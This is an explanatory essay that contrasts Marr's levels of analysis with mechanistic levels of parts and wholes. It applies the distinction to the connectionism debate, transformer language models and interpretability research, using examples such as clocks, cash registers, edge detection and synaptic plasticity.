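# Levels of analysis and levels of mechanism in the explanation of cognition

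## Two meanings of "level" and the dispute over neural networks

Cognitive science tries to explain abilities such as seeing, remembering and understanding a sentence by the processes that produce them. Most cognitive scientists accept that such explanations come at several levels, and so do researchers who study artificial neural networks, the computing systems behind today's AI models. They agree less about what a level is. Sometimes "level" means a way of describing a system, so that a brain can be described by the task it performs, the procedure it follows, or the tissue that carries out the procedure. At other times it means a position in a hierarchy of wholes and parts, with the brain above its regions and the regions above their neurons. A dispute that began in the 1980s, over whether neural networks can be theories of the mind, depends in part on which meaning is used.

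### The clock and its gears

One can ask what a pendulum clock does and why. It keeps time, moving its hour hand thirty degrees every hour, because people need to know when to meet. One can also ask how it keeps time. It counts the pendulum's swings, each of which takes one second, with sixty swings to a minute and sixty minutes to an hour. Finally, one can ask which parts do the counting. These include brass wheels, steel axles and a falling weight.

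All three answers describe the same object. The brass, cut and arranged as it is, *is* the timekeeper rather than a part inside it. Each answer also allows more than one answer to the next question. A sundial keeps time without counting anything. A quartz watch does count, but it uses a chip to count the vibrations of a crystal. Philosophers call this multiple realizability. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on levels of analysis treats it as essential to the approach that the vision scientist David Marr made famous in 1982. A *level of analysis*, in Marr's sense, is one of these three descriptions of a single system: what it computes and why, by what procedure, and in what material.

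The clock contains a gear train, a series of meshing gears that slows the motion the pendulum lets through, so that one hand goes round once an hour and the other once every twelve hours. The clock, the gear train and a single gear in it are three different things, each smaller than the last, not three descriptions of the same thing. The gear train is below the clock because it is a working part of the clock's timekeeping, and the gear is below the gear train because it is a working part of what the gear train does. The philosopher Carl Craver calls positions in such a hierarchy *levels of mechanism*.

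To be a mechanism, something must have parts, and those parts must be organized. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on mechanistic explanation contrasts a mantle clock with a pile of sand. Grains of sand contribute to the mass of the pile wherever they lie, so swapping two of equal weight leaves the mass unchanged. But swapping two wheels of different sizes in a clock makes it jam or show the wrong time, because what the parts do for the whole depends on where they sit, in what order they move and what they push against.

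The two meanings are harder to keep apart for a brain than for a clock, where nobody confuses brass with a gear. "Neurons" can mean the material in which a whole procedure runs, like the clock's brass, or the parts that do the work, like its gears. "The brain does this at the level of neurons" can be read either way, and much of the argument over neural networks uses sentences like it.

### Symbols and networks

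Two pictures of the mind compete in that argument. On the older, *classical* picture, thinking resembles what a digital computer does with strings of symbols. The philosopher Fodor and the cognitive scientist Pylyshyn set out what makes an architecture classical in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). A classical architecture works on representations, which are internal states that stand for something. Its complex representations have parts, or constituents, that are themselves representations, and its operations respond to that structure.

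Their example is a machine that writes P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on its tape. Given "A and B", it writes "A"; given "(A or B or C) and (D or E or F)", it writes "(A or B or C)". One operation covers both cases, and any longer ones, because it depends only on the form of the expression. The token "A and B" literally contains a token of "A".

On the classical picture, a machine must explicitly contain the symbols it works on but not the rules it follows, although readers often assume the rules must be explicit too. As Fodor and Pylyshyn point out, an engineer could wire a rule into the machine without storing it as text. They also mean the structure of the symbols literally. When one symbol is part of another, some physical relation between brain states must correspond to that, and the physical states so related must cause the behaviour. The classical picture is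 therefore a claim about brains as well as programs, although it leaves open which physical relation this is.

A *connectionist model* is a network of simple units joined by connections of different strengths, or weights. Each unit has an activation, which is a number. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, a unit's activation is usually calculated by multiplying the activation of each unit that feeds it by the weight of the connection, adding the results, and adjusting the sum, for instance by setting it to zero if it falls below a threshold. Suppose a unit has a threshold of 1 and receives input from two others, each through a weight of 0.6. If one has an activation of 1 and the other 0, the sum is 0.6 and the unit stays inactive. If both have an activation of 1, the sum is 1.2 and the unit becomes active. The unit therefore behaves like the word "and",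 though it contains no expression with parts.

Fodor and Pylyshyn imagine a network that draws the same inference as the tape machine. Activity in a node labeled "A and B" causes activity in a node labeled "A". The network is organized differently from the machine because the "A and B" node is linked to the "A" node only causally and does not contain it as a part. The labels are only for the reader, so erasing or swapping them does not affect how the network runs, whereas changing the symbols on the tape changes what the classical machine does next.

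Many networks use *distributed representations*, in which a pattern of activity across many units stands for a dog, say, and no single unit stands for anything a person would recognize. An overlapping pattern across the same units might stand for a wolf. Part of a pattern need not represent part of what the whole pattern represents, so a distributed representation can lack constituents in the classical sense even though it has parts. People on both sides of the dispute have sometimes confused having parts with having constituents.

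Networks get their weights from training. In the most widely used method, backpropagation, a program repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network on examples to produce the past tense of English verbs, without giving it the rule "add -ed". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it learned 460 verbs in about 200 rounds of training and did fairly well on verbs it had not met. Partway through training, it produced forms like "broked", a kind of mistake children also make. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that the network did badly on some unfamiliar regular verbs, which they took as a sign that networks match patterns and do not master rules.

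### From connectionist networks to language models

Today's language models belong to this family. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proved in 1943 that networks of idealized neurons can compute any logical function, and in 1958 Frank Rosenblatt showed that a network with adjustable weights could learn to classify patterns. Interest in neural networks revived in the 1980s, but researchers then waited years for enough data and computing power. Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*, dates the turning point to the mid-2000s, when researchers began to train much larger networks effectively.

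In 1991 Jeffrey Elman trained small networks to predict the next word in sentences built from 23 words. The sentences contained relative clauses, so in "any man that chases dogs that chase cats runs" a network had to match "runs" to "man" across two plural nouns. After intensive training, some of his networks activated all and only the grammatical continuations, even in sentences they had not seen. Large language models also learn by predicting text, but from vastly more of it. Another step toward these models was the word embedding, a list of numbers representing a word, which a network learns by predicting which words occur near it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes word embeddings as a turning point.

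Most current models use a design from 2017, the transformer. It splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Such a list is called an *activation vector* and holds the activations at one point in the network while it processes a particular input. The vector then passes through a stack of *layers*, each of which has an attention part and a feed-forward part. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), the attention part computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, and the feed-forward part then does the same with the sum. The vector that leaves a layer is therefore the vector that entered it plus these two results. It carries a running total of everything that earlier layers have added, which is called the residual stream.

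The feed-forward part works on each token's vector separately. Information travels from one token to another only through the attention part, which consists of several *attention heads*. Each head computes a query for the current token and compares it with a key for every token it can draw on, which in most language models means the current token and those before it. The head then brings over information from those tokens in proportion to how well their keys match the query. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) distinguishes a vertical flow, up through the layers at one token, from a horizontal flow between tokens. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token. A text of a thousand tokens therefore gives a thousand vectors, and the model revises each one 64 times, twice in each layer.

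A later layer is not at a higher level than an earlier one in either of the senses above, though the vocabulary can suggest that it is. Layers 3 and 20 are both parts of the same network, and one comes after the other, like two wheels in a gear train.

### The charge of 1988

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network needs structured symbols to explain why anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John", and that a network with such symbols merely implements a classical architecture. Connectionism would then be, at best, a theory of how brains carry out the symbolic processes that psychology already describes.

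How much this diminishes connectionism depends on what kind of level implementation is. If the network is the material that carries out a symbolic procedure, like the brass in a counting machine, a psychologist can describe the procedure and leave the material to others. If the network's units are working parts of the mind, as gears are of a clock, an explanation of how the mind works seems incomplete without them. Fodor and Pylyshyn use both conceptions. They introduce levels with a series ordered by size, from quarks through molecules and rocks to galaxies, but they explain implementation with the example of a program and the computer that runs it.

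The dispute now extends to modern neural networks. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) tested a transformer that other researchers had presented as an answer to the 1988 argument. It struggled with rules even slightly different from those in its training. They add that success would not have settled the matter, because Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked for an explanation of systematic behaviour, not just the behaviour itself. Millière, by contrast, thinks the evidence shows that modern networks do compute over representations with real constituents. He considers "mere implementation" the wrong description because these constituents are of a looser kind than the classical picture requires, but he notes that the verdict depends on contested assumptions about what implementation is.

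### Looking inside the models

In the 1980s the participants had to argue largely from what networks could and could not learn to do. Researchers can now examine the inside of a trained network in some detail, and the field of *interpretability* explains the behaviour of trained AI models by what happens inside them. The field is needed because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

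Some findings are easy to picture. In image-recognition networks, early layers respond to edges and deeper ones to more complex patterns. In text networks of the mid-2010s, researchers found single units that kept track of quotation marks or brackets. Activation vectors in a large language model are harder for people to read because each is a list of thousands of numbers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to turn a vector into an English description and another copy to rebuild the vector from the description alone. If the rebuilt vector is closer to the original, the description must have carried more of the original information, but the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true.

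People in the field also talk about levels in both senses. In the December *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the group at the AI company Anthropic had long aimed to decompose networks into interpretable components and describe how those components interact to support behaviour. This aim fits levels of mechanism, because it explains a whole through its parts, as one might explain a clock. Lindsey added that the group's newer work includes studies of "model cognition at different levels of abstraction", which sounds closer to Marr's levels of analysis.

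How do the two notions of level differ when the system is a brain or a neural network rather than a clock? Which notion does the charge of mere implementation depend on? And which do interpretability researchers rely on when they report finding out how a model does something?

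## Marr's three levels of analysis

David Marr introduced his levels of analysis because he thought research on vision had stalled. Physiologists had learned to record from single nerve cells by the 1940s, and in the 1950s and 1960s the method brought striking results. Horace Barlow found cells in the frog's retina that fire most strongly when a small dark disc moves quickly to and fro. A frog that sees such a disc will often turn toward it, jump and snap, so the cells looked like "bug detectors". By 1972 Barlow held that one could understand the nervous system by describing what each cell passes on to other cells and how it responds to what they send. Marr shared the excitement about these findings. According to the theory he published in 1969 of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in learning movements, each of its 15 million Purkinje cells can learn more than 200 patterns.

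In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision*, Marr (1982) recalls that nothing comparable followed in the 1970s. The leading physiologists turned to other questions, and nobody worked out what the visual cortex does. He thought this was because recording describes the behaviour of cells without explaining it. Physiologists had found cells that respond to hands, for instance, but this did not enable anyone to program a computer to detect hands. He applied the same test to his own theory of the cerebellum. Even if it was true, an engineer could learn from it only that a versatile mechanical arm would need a large, simple memory at some point, not why it would need one or what to put in it.

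More recordings would not have closed this gap. Marr compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone, because understanding a feather's structure requires some knowledge of aerodynamics. Early work on computer vision had a similar gap. Researchers tried one trick after another for finding edges in images, but no one had stated precisely what an edge-finding program should do.

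Marr proposed that understanding an information-processing system requires answering three questions. The first is what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute, and he called the answer the computational theory. The second is how the system represents its input and output and what algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, it uses. He called this the level of representation and algorithm. The third is how a physical device carries out the algorithm, which he called the level of hardware implementation.

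### The cash register

Marr's example is a supermarket cash register. It computes addition, which takes a pair of numbers, such as 3 and 4, to a third number, 7. The order and grouping of the numbers do not affect the total, and adding zero changes nothing. These facts hold for any system of numerals.

The register should add because addition matches what shoppers think they owe. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which goods reach the cashier, or on whether the shopper sorts them into two piles and pays for each separately. Someone who buys an item and returns it for a refund should end up having spent nothing. Multiplication would break these rules because a single free item would reduce a $40 bill to zero.

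According to Marr, it is a theorem that these conditions define addition. The condition about piles rules out the most alternatives. Someone who pays for a $3 item and a $4 item separately spends $7, so the register must also charge $7 for the two together. The method is to find facts about the task that leave as few candidate functions as possible.

To build a register, an engineer must choose numerals and a procedure for adding them. With decimal numerals, one adds the rightmost digits first and carries when the sum exceeds 9. For 37 + 25, 7 and 5 make 12, so one writes 2 and carries 1, and then 3, 2 and 1 make 6, which gives 62. In binary the same sum is 100101 + 11001 = 111110, and one carries whenever a column exceeds 1. The choice of numerals matters because each system makes some information explicit and makes the rest harder to see. In decimal, it is easy to see that 1,000 is a power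 of ten but takes work to tell whether 4,096 is a power of two, while in binary the powers of two are the easy ones to recognize.

The third level is the hardware, which might represent digits as positions of a notched wheel or as electrical states of a circuit. A child who adds on paper from right to left may be following the same algorithm as the cash register's transistors. Marr's most extreme example is a machine built from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, that uses a standard algorithm to play tic-tac-toe without losing.

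### Finding edges

The designer of the cash register could tell us what it is for, but researchers have to discover what the visual system computes. Marr's best-known attempt to do this, set out in *Theory of Edge Detection* (Marr and Hildreth, 1980), concerns edge detection, the first step from an array of light intensities to a description of objects.

One row of an image might have brightness values 10, 10, 10, 20, 40, 50, 50, 50. Brightness rises most steeply between 20 and 40. The differences between neighbours are 0, 0, 10, 20, 10, 0, 0, which peak at that point. The differences between those differences are 0, 10, 10, −10, −10, 0, which switch from positive to negative at the same point. Such a switch of sign is called a *zero-crossing*. One can therefore find where brightness changes most sharply by looking for zero-crossings in the second derivative, the continuous version of these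 second differences.

Real images contain changes at every scale, from the grain of a wall to the shadow across it, so the theory begins with blurring. Blurring replaces the brightness at each point with a weighted average of the brightness around it. The weights come from a bell-shaped Gaussian function, G, whose width σ sets the scale. If I(x, y) is the image and ∗ stands for the blurring operation, called convolution, the edges at that scale lie among the points where

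∇²(G ∗ I) = 0

and the value changes sign. The symbol ∇², the Laplacian, stands for the sum of the second derivatives in the horizontal and vertical directions. Blurring and differentiating can be done in one step, since ∇²(G ∗ I) = (∇²G) ∗ I, with a filter whose weight at distance r from its centre is

∇²G(r) = −(1/πσ⁴) (1 − r²/2σ²) exp(−r²/2σ²).

The weights have one sign in a central disc of radius σ√2 and the opposite sign in the ring around it.

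Marr and Hildreth chose the Gaussian filter partly because the physical causes of intensity changes in images are local. Intensity changes come from changes in lighting and in the reflectance of surfaces, their orientation, or their distance from the viewer. The visible world consists of creases, marks and shadows, not waves that spread across the whole scene, so each blurred value should draw only on nearby points. But the filter should also respond to a narrow range of scales, which conflicts with keeping it local. Only the Gaussian achieves the best possible compromise between these two requirements.

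So far the theory locates changes in an array of numbers. Marr insisted that calling these changes edges requires a justification, because "edge" suggests a physical boundary. The justification is that light reflected from a scene often changes sharply along physical edges, such as the boundaries of objects. A second derivative is therefore a sensible function for this task, whereas a logarithm or a factorization would be useless. The physical causes are also local, which helps to distinguish real edges from accidental ones. If zero-crossings appear at the same place and orientation in filters of neighbouring sizes, the visual system can assume that a single physical change produced them. If they do not coincide, there are probably two causes, such as a soft shadow lying across a sharp mark.

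A program can find the crossings by filtering the image at several sizes, marking the changes of sign and combining the results. It could instead take second derivatives in many directions, which gives the same lines of crossings as long as brightness varies evenly along the edge. Marr and Hildreth preferred the Laplacian because it has no direction, so one filtering operation replaces several. This reason concerns the amount of computation rather than physical edges, so computational theory and algorithm are harder to separate here than in the cash register example.

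As for the hardware, physiologists had known since 1953 that many of the cells that carry signals out of the retina respond to light in a small central disc and in the opposite way to light in the ring around it. The filter has the same layout. Marr proposed that these cells compute the filtered image, some carrying its positive values and others its negative ones. A further cell that fires only when two neighbours of opposite type are both active would then detect a zero-crossing. Whether retinal cells compute exactly this function is arguable, but the proposal offers a reason for the recorded shape of their receptive fields, which is the kind of explanation Marr had found missing from the physiology.

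### Why the eyes need an integrator

Marr's computational level covers both what a system computes and why, but his readers often drop the question of why. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, use an example from the control of eye movements to show what this leaves out.

To move the eyes and hold them in place, the brain needs signals for the eyes' position as well as for their velocity. Many of the signals that reach the control system carry velocity only, whether the eyes are jumping to a new target, following a moving one or compensating for a turn of the head. In cats, monkeys and goldfish, a network located in two small regions of the brainstem converts velocity signals for horizontal movements into position signals. It does so by integration, the mathematical operation that adds up a changing rate over time:

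position now = starting position + ∫ velocity dt.

If the velocity signal stands for 20 degrees per second and lasts half a second, the network's output shifts by an amount that stands for 10 degrees.

Suppose a physiologist has traced every connection in the network and shown how the cells integrate. The physiologist would know what the network computes and how, but not why a system for moving eyes should integrate rather than multiply or factorize. It integrates because the eye's position is the integral of its velocity. An eye that turns at 20 degrees per second for half a second ends up 10 degrees from where it started. Two signals in the brainstem have the same mathematical relation as the eye's velocity and position, and this match makes the network's output a correct position. Studying the network alone could not reveal the match, because half of it lies outside the network.

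The match also helped researchers identify the function. Recordings had shown that the network receives velocity signals and produces position signals. Theorists already knew that position is the integral of velocity, so they quickly inferred that the network integrates. This worked because the physics was familiar and simple. Bechtel and Shagrir think Marr was too optimistic about how often the environment provides such obvious clues.

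### One system under three descriptions

As with the clock, the three descriptions in each of these examples apply to the same system. The wiring of the register's transistors makes it carry digits, and by carrying digits it adds. In this relation, called realization, having the property described at the lower level makes a thing have the property described at the higher level. The "why", however, does not follow from the wiring, since the same register in a world with different ideas about prices would still add but would no longer produce the right bill.

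A description at one level does not determine the description at the level below. Marr and Tomaso Poggio devised two algorithms, in 1976 and 1979, for matching the images from the two eyes, a step in seeing depth. Both had the same computational theory, but experiments on human perception persuaded Marr and Poggio that the brain uses something like the 1979 algorithm and not the 1976 one. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, gives another example, the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies. An engineer with fast digital memory will compute it by a serial procedure, and one with a laser and photographic plates will use a parallel optical procedure. A single algorithm can also run on many materials, as the child and the cash register show. Marr uses "implementing" both for choosing an algorithm for a function and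 for building a device for an algorithm. In the narrower and now more common usage, implementation means that a particular system carries out a procedure.

Marr called the three levels loosely coupled, because some algorithms are easier to run on given hardware than others. Nerve fibres grow in three dimensions, and a brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as cells. In a conventional computer, the number of connections is closer to the number of switching elements, so engineers often prefer algorithms that take one step at a time.

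Loose coupling also means that a question about vision may need an answer at one level and not another. The afterimage that follows a glance at a light bulb comes mainly from the physical machinery of the eye. The Necker cube is a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations. Part of the explanation is presumably a neural network with two stable states, but few people would accept an explanation that didn't mention that two different solid cubes fit the same drawing.

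### Pylyshyn's and Newell's levels

Zenon Pylyshyn, Fodor's co-author in the dispute over connectionism, also distinguished three levels. At the semantic level, a system's states are about things. At the syntactic or symbolic level, the system manipulates symbols by their form. The third level is physical or biological. The cash register's total stands for $62 at the semantic level, is a "6" followed by a "2" at the syntactic level, and is a set of voltages at the physical level. The philosopher Ron McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, pairs these levels one to one with Marr's computation, algorithm and implementation.

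Newell (1980), in *The Knowledge Level*, starts from the way engineers describe a computer, as electronic devices, circuits, logic or a program. Each level has its own medium, components, laws for combining the components, and laws that relate the behaviour of the whole to its components and structure. One can define each level without mentioning the others, and programmers can work without knowing about circuits, but each level also reduces to the one below. Newell proposes a knowledge level above the program, or symbol, level. Its medium is knowledge, and its law of behaviour is that an agent does what its knowledge indicates will serve its goals. If someone wants milk and knows that the shop closes at six, one can predict that they will leave before six without knowing how their brain stores the closing time.

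Shagrir and Bechtel argue in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena* that Marr's computational level is not the same as Pylyshyn's semantic level or Newell's knowledge level. On their reading, Pylyshyn and Newell merge Marr's computational and algorithmic levels into a single symbolic level and then add a new level above it. Marr's examples support this reading. The formula for edge detection does not mention knowledge or goals, and the question of why a cash register should add is not about what its symbols mean.

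The schemes also differ in how much they separate the levels. Pylyshyn hypothesized that a symbolic or algorithmic vocabulary is enough by itself to explain a natural domain of human functioning, roughly perceiving, reasoning and acting. Marr thought that one could often study a level separately, but that fully understanding a system requires answers at all three.

### What is the computational level?

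Marr said little in general terms about his computational level, and philosophers have interpreted it differently. Most read it as a specification of the task, such as deriving edges from light intensities in early vision, and think the real explanation begins with the algorithm. A task does need specifying before anyone can explain how a system performs it, and the specification can take long research. But physiologists knew well before Marr that cells in the visual cortex respond to oriented lines. If the computational level specified no more than that, the label "theory" would overstate what it offers, and Daniel Dennett, who reads Marr this way, does call the label misleading.

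Another reading is based on the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, what speakers know about their language, and performance, how they use it in real time. The computational level would describe an ideal, and the other two levels the imperfect reality. Marr himself called Chomsky's grammar a true computational theory because it specifies the structure of a sentence without specifying how a listener finds it, and he thought it a mistake to criticize the grammar for not being runnable as a program. This reading also allows a system to make errors and still count as computing a function. As McClamrock observes, an adding machine that goes wrong only on enormous numbers is still an adder for most purposes, while one that goes wrong on anything above 7 probably is not. But the ideal must stay close to what the system does. Bechtel and Shagrir contrast Marr with Bayesian psychologists,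 who work out what an ideal reasoner should compute and assume that people approximate it. Marr wanted to identify the function that the visual system actually computes, even if the description idealizes it.

Frances Egan takes the computational level to be a mathematical description. On her view, it describes the retina as computing ∇²G ∗ I, and the same description would apply to a device that computed this function but had nothing to do with light. She calls the claim that the inputs represent light intensities a "gloss", which connects the mathematics to the ability we wanted to explain. Egan's account captures the precision of Marr's theories. Many devices respond to edges in some way, but an exact function lets researchers test a proposed mechanism against measurements. Egan plays down the step from zero-crossings to edges, although the mathematics does not guarantee that a zero-crossing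 marks the boundary of an object.

Shagrir and Bechtel read a computational theory as stating a function and showing how it fits the environment, and they treat the second step as central. Their example is the matching of the two eyes' images. If each eye sees four dots in a row, there are sixteen possible pairings of a left dot with a right dot, and only four are correct. Marr and Poggio's function allows each dot at most one match and requires disparity, the difference in a dot's position between the two images, to vary smoothly almost everywhere. It finds the correct pairs because a point on a surface is in one place at a time and most surfaces are smooth. If objects were spiky instead, a brain could compute the same function perfectly and still match the wrong dots.

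This reading accounts for more of what Marr wrote than the others do, including his insistence on "why", but it has to be applied loosely. The match between system and world is usually approximate, and Marr never discusses it in those terms. In the cash register the constraints come from ideas about fair payment, so "environment" has to cover social practices as well as physics. Researchers may also find a fit wherever they look for one. Zednik notes in *Mechanisms in Cognitive Science* that when behaviour departs from the best solution to a task, Bayesian researchers often revise their description of the task until the two agree. He defends the practice as an efficient way to find out what a system does and why, but critics dismiss it as fitting the theory to the data after the fact. This criticism does not apply to the eye-movement example, because the relation between velocity and position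 was known long before anyone recorded from the brainstem. Some philosophers focus instead on the system's internal workings and treat computational explanations as incomplete descriptions of mechanisms.

### Perspectives, not layers

McClamrock argues that Marr's distinction gives no reason to think that a brain has exactly three levels. Computers run programs inside programs, each with its own operations, and whether brains contain similar nesting is an empirical question.

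He argues that the step from one of Marr's levels to the next combines two different changes. One is a change of grain, in which a single operation is broken into smaller ones. The other is a change of context, in which an item is described by itself instead of by its role in a larger system. Context can change while grain stays the same. In a carburetor, the same valve is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them. Similarly, a programmer who reads a raw number in a computer's memory as a command rather than a quantity to add has learned the number's role without moving to a larger or smaller unit. Going from "the register adds prices" to "the register writes 2 and carries 1" involves both changes, because it breaks addition into steps and describes marks instead of prices. Since the two changes can occur separately, Marr's levels do not form a single scale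 along which levels could be counted.

McClamrock instead treats computation, algorithm and implementation as three perspectives on a system of any size. When we analyze the whole register, the circuit that handles carrying is part of the implementation. But we can also ask what this circuit computes (whether a column exceeds 9), why (because decimal numerals need it), by what procedure and in what material. The same questions apply to a larger system, such as the shop's accounts, in which the whole register is one device among others. The implementation also need not be physical, since one program can carry out the basic operations of another. McClamrock adds that it is therefore pointless to fight over who has *the* algorithmic level, as the psychologist Donald Broadbent and the connectionists McClelland and Rumelhart did in 1985.

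Marr's own texts lend this some support. In 1982 he wrote that one needs to understand a cash register at several levels, and that it is perhaps most useful to think of three. In the 1976 memo *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, Marr and Poggio had listed four, with mechanisms below the algorithm and the hardware that realizes those mechanisms at the bottom. Marr's other paper of that year gives adders and memories as examples of mechanisms, and transistors, neurons and synapses as examples of basic components. A transistor is part of an adder rather than another description of it, so the scheme at that stage mixed parts with descriptions.

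The 1982 version removes that step but keeps some relations between parts and wholes. An algorithm describes the entire register by dividing what the register does into steps. Adding the rightmost column is part of adding 37 and 25, even though "follows the carrying procedure" and "adds" both describe the same machine.

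## Levels of mechanism: wholes and their working parts

Marr's three descriptions apply to a single system and don't depend on dividing it into parts. Craver and Bechtel use "level" differently. They start from how biologists explain what an organism does, which is to find the parts responsible and show how they work together.

The roundworm *C. elegans* is a simple example. If you tap it on the head, it backs away. Biologists know all its neurons and how they connect, and they can explain this movement from start to finish. Touch-sensitive neurons, including one called ALML, turn the tap into an electrical signal, which travels through a network of other neurons to motor neurons. These drive the muscles that move the worm backwards. Each neuron depends on channels in its membrane that let charged particles through.

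In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021) define a mechanism as a collection of things whose organized activities and interactions account for some phenomenon. On this definition, a worm has one mechanism for backing away and another for feeding, rather than a single mechanism for the whole worm. A neuron may contribute to the first without contributing to the second. Even a stopped clock has working parts only because we can imagine it running and ask which pieces would contribute to that.

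The definition of a lower level uses four letters. S is the whole and ψ (psi) is what it does, while X is a part and φ (phi) is what the part does. If S is the worm, S's ψ-ing could be its backing away, and X's φ-ing could be the firing of the ALML neuron. The definition, from Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, then comes to this:

X's φ-ing is lower than S's ψ-ing if and only if X is a component, and its φ-ing an activity, in S's ψ-ing.

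A component is a part whose activity contributes to what the whole does. Most parts are not components. Craver (2015), in *Levels*, gives the example of a pool player called Eric, whose hair contributes nothing to his team's victory. The contraction of a muscle in his arm contributes to his shot, and the shot contributes to the victory, so the contraction is a component in both the shot and the victory. A component can also lack the clear boundaries of an ordinary object. A synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another, consists of the tip of one cell, a patch of another and the gap between them, so it is neither a cell nor part of one. Biologists treat it as one thing because its pieces together pass on a signal.

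### From the maze to the receptor

Craver's main example is spatial memory. When a rat learns to run efficiently through a maze, the learning is the activity of the whole, S's ψ-ing. One component is the hippocampus, a region deep in the brain that forms a kind of map of locations and directions in the maze. The rat's learning depends on this map, so the hippocampus's map-making is one level below the learning.

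The hippocampus can make a map partly because its synapses change. When one neuron rapidly and repeatedly stimulates another, the synapse between them can strengthen, so that the same signal later has a larger effect on the receiving neuron. Neuroscientists call this long-term potentiation (LTP). LTP is a level below map-making because it contributes to it.

LTP has its own components, including the NMDA receptor, a protein in the receiving cell's membrane that contains a channel for ions (electrically charged atoms or molecules). The sending cell releases glutamate, a chemical that binds to the receptor. The channel lets ions through only if the receiving cell is already active, because otherwise a magnesium ion blocks it. When the block lifts, calcium flows in and sets off the changes that strengthen the synapse. A biochemist could go further down and ask how the protein changes shape as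 the channel opens.

No single component explains the activity above it. LTP also involves making new proteins and changing the structure of the receiving cell, and Craver notes that thousands of researchers have not uncovered all of it in forty years of work. Researchers often study one level at a time: LTP in cells grown in a dish, the hippocampus in very thin slices, and learning in rats that swim in a pool of milky water. This is often the only practical way to study them, but a part may behave differently in a dish than in a working brain, where other parts act on it.

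### The hippocampus and the horse

In 1958 the philosophers Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam divided the world into six layers: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, organisms and societies. In a scheme like this, one can compare the levels of any two things, whereas levels of mechanism allow comparisons only within a single mechanism. According to Povich and Craver, it makes no sense to ask whether hippocampi are higher or lower than horses, because they are not components in the same mechanism. But a particular horse's hippocampus may well be at a lower level than that horse's finding its way back to the stable.

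Even the claim that cells are at a lower level than organs is misleading. A neuron that helps its hippocampus make maps is at a lower level than that map-making, but not at a lower level than anything a kidney does. It may not even be at a lower level than everything its hippocampus does, since it could contribute to some of those activities and not others.

Researchers therefore have to discover how many levels a system has. Herbert Simon, Newell's long-time collaborator, gave a reason to expect several levels in anything that has evolved. He imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose work is sometimes interrupted. Tempus has to hold every piece in place until the watch is finished, so an interruption undoes all the work on that watch. Hora builds small stable units and then combines them, and loses only the current unit when interrupted. Evolution should likewise favour organisms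 built from stable units, which are themselves built from smaller ones.

But not every mechanism has such units. Povich and Craver mention regular networks of simple nodes, which have no separable groups between the individual nodes and the whole network. A connectionist model might be like this, or training might have produced intermediate components in it. The definition allows either possibility, and only examining the particular network could settle which is true.

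### Why parts do not cause their wholes

The philosopher David Lewis held that causes must be distinct from their effects, so saying a whole sentence cannot cause the saying of its first half. Similarly, if the firing of the worm's neurons is part of its backing away, then neither literally causes the other. The opening of NMDA receptors is an early stage of LTP, so it cannot cause LTP as a whole. Confusion arises because "LTP" sometimes means only the strengthened synapse at the end of the process, which the opening of the receptors does cause.

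Even so, wholes often seem to act on their parts. In *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, Craver and Bechtel (2007) give the example of Hal, whose muscle cells take up more glucose after he starts a game of tennis, as if the game itself had changed their chemistry. Nerve signals make his muscles contract, contraction uses up the cells' immediate supply of energy, and the products of that reaction allow glucose to break down faster. The nerve signals are part of Hal's playing tennis, and they cause the changes in his cells in the ordinary way. Craver and Bechtel call this a mechanistically mediated effect. It combines causation between parts with the relation of part to whole, and requires no further causation from the game to the cells.

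They treat apparent causation from the bottom up in the same way. If a general dies of a heart attack, her heart stops supplying her tissues with oxygen and her other organs fail. She is then dead, and her death is not a further event that the failure of her organs causes. Similarly, an assassin who stops her bodily functions does not have to do anything more to kill her. A virus that kills a general is different, because it is a small thing that harms a large one and not one of her working parts.

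Craver and Bechtel admit that these arguments are not decisive, since someone could revise the concept of causation to allow causes between wholes and parts. They argue that this revision is unnecessary because ordinary causes and part-whole relations already account for the examples.

### Size, sums and stages

Components cannot be larger than the wholes they belong to, so lower levels tend to contain smaller things. But a difference in size does not by itself put two things at different levels. A five-millimetre louse can attach to a thirteen-metre gray whale, and neither is at a higher level of mechanism than the other.

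Not every relation between a whole and its parts is mechanistic. Philosophers call a pile of sand an aggregate, because its mass is just the sum of the masses of its grains. The current through an ion channel is likewise the sum of the charges that ions carry through it in a given time. Craver imagines someone moulding the cells of a hippocampus into a bust of the Dalai Lama. Mass is an aggregate property, so the bust would have the same mass as the hippocampus. But it could not store a map, because that depends on how the cells connect and when they fire. Many things real brains do depend both on the flow of ions across membranes, which is close to a simple sum, and on precise arrangements of cells.

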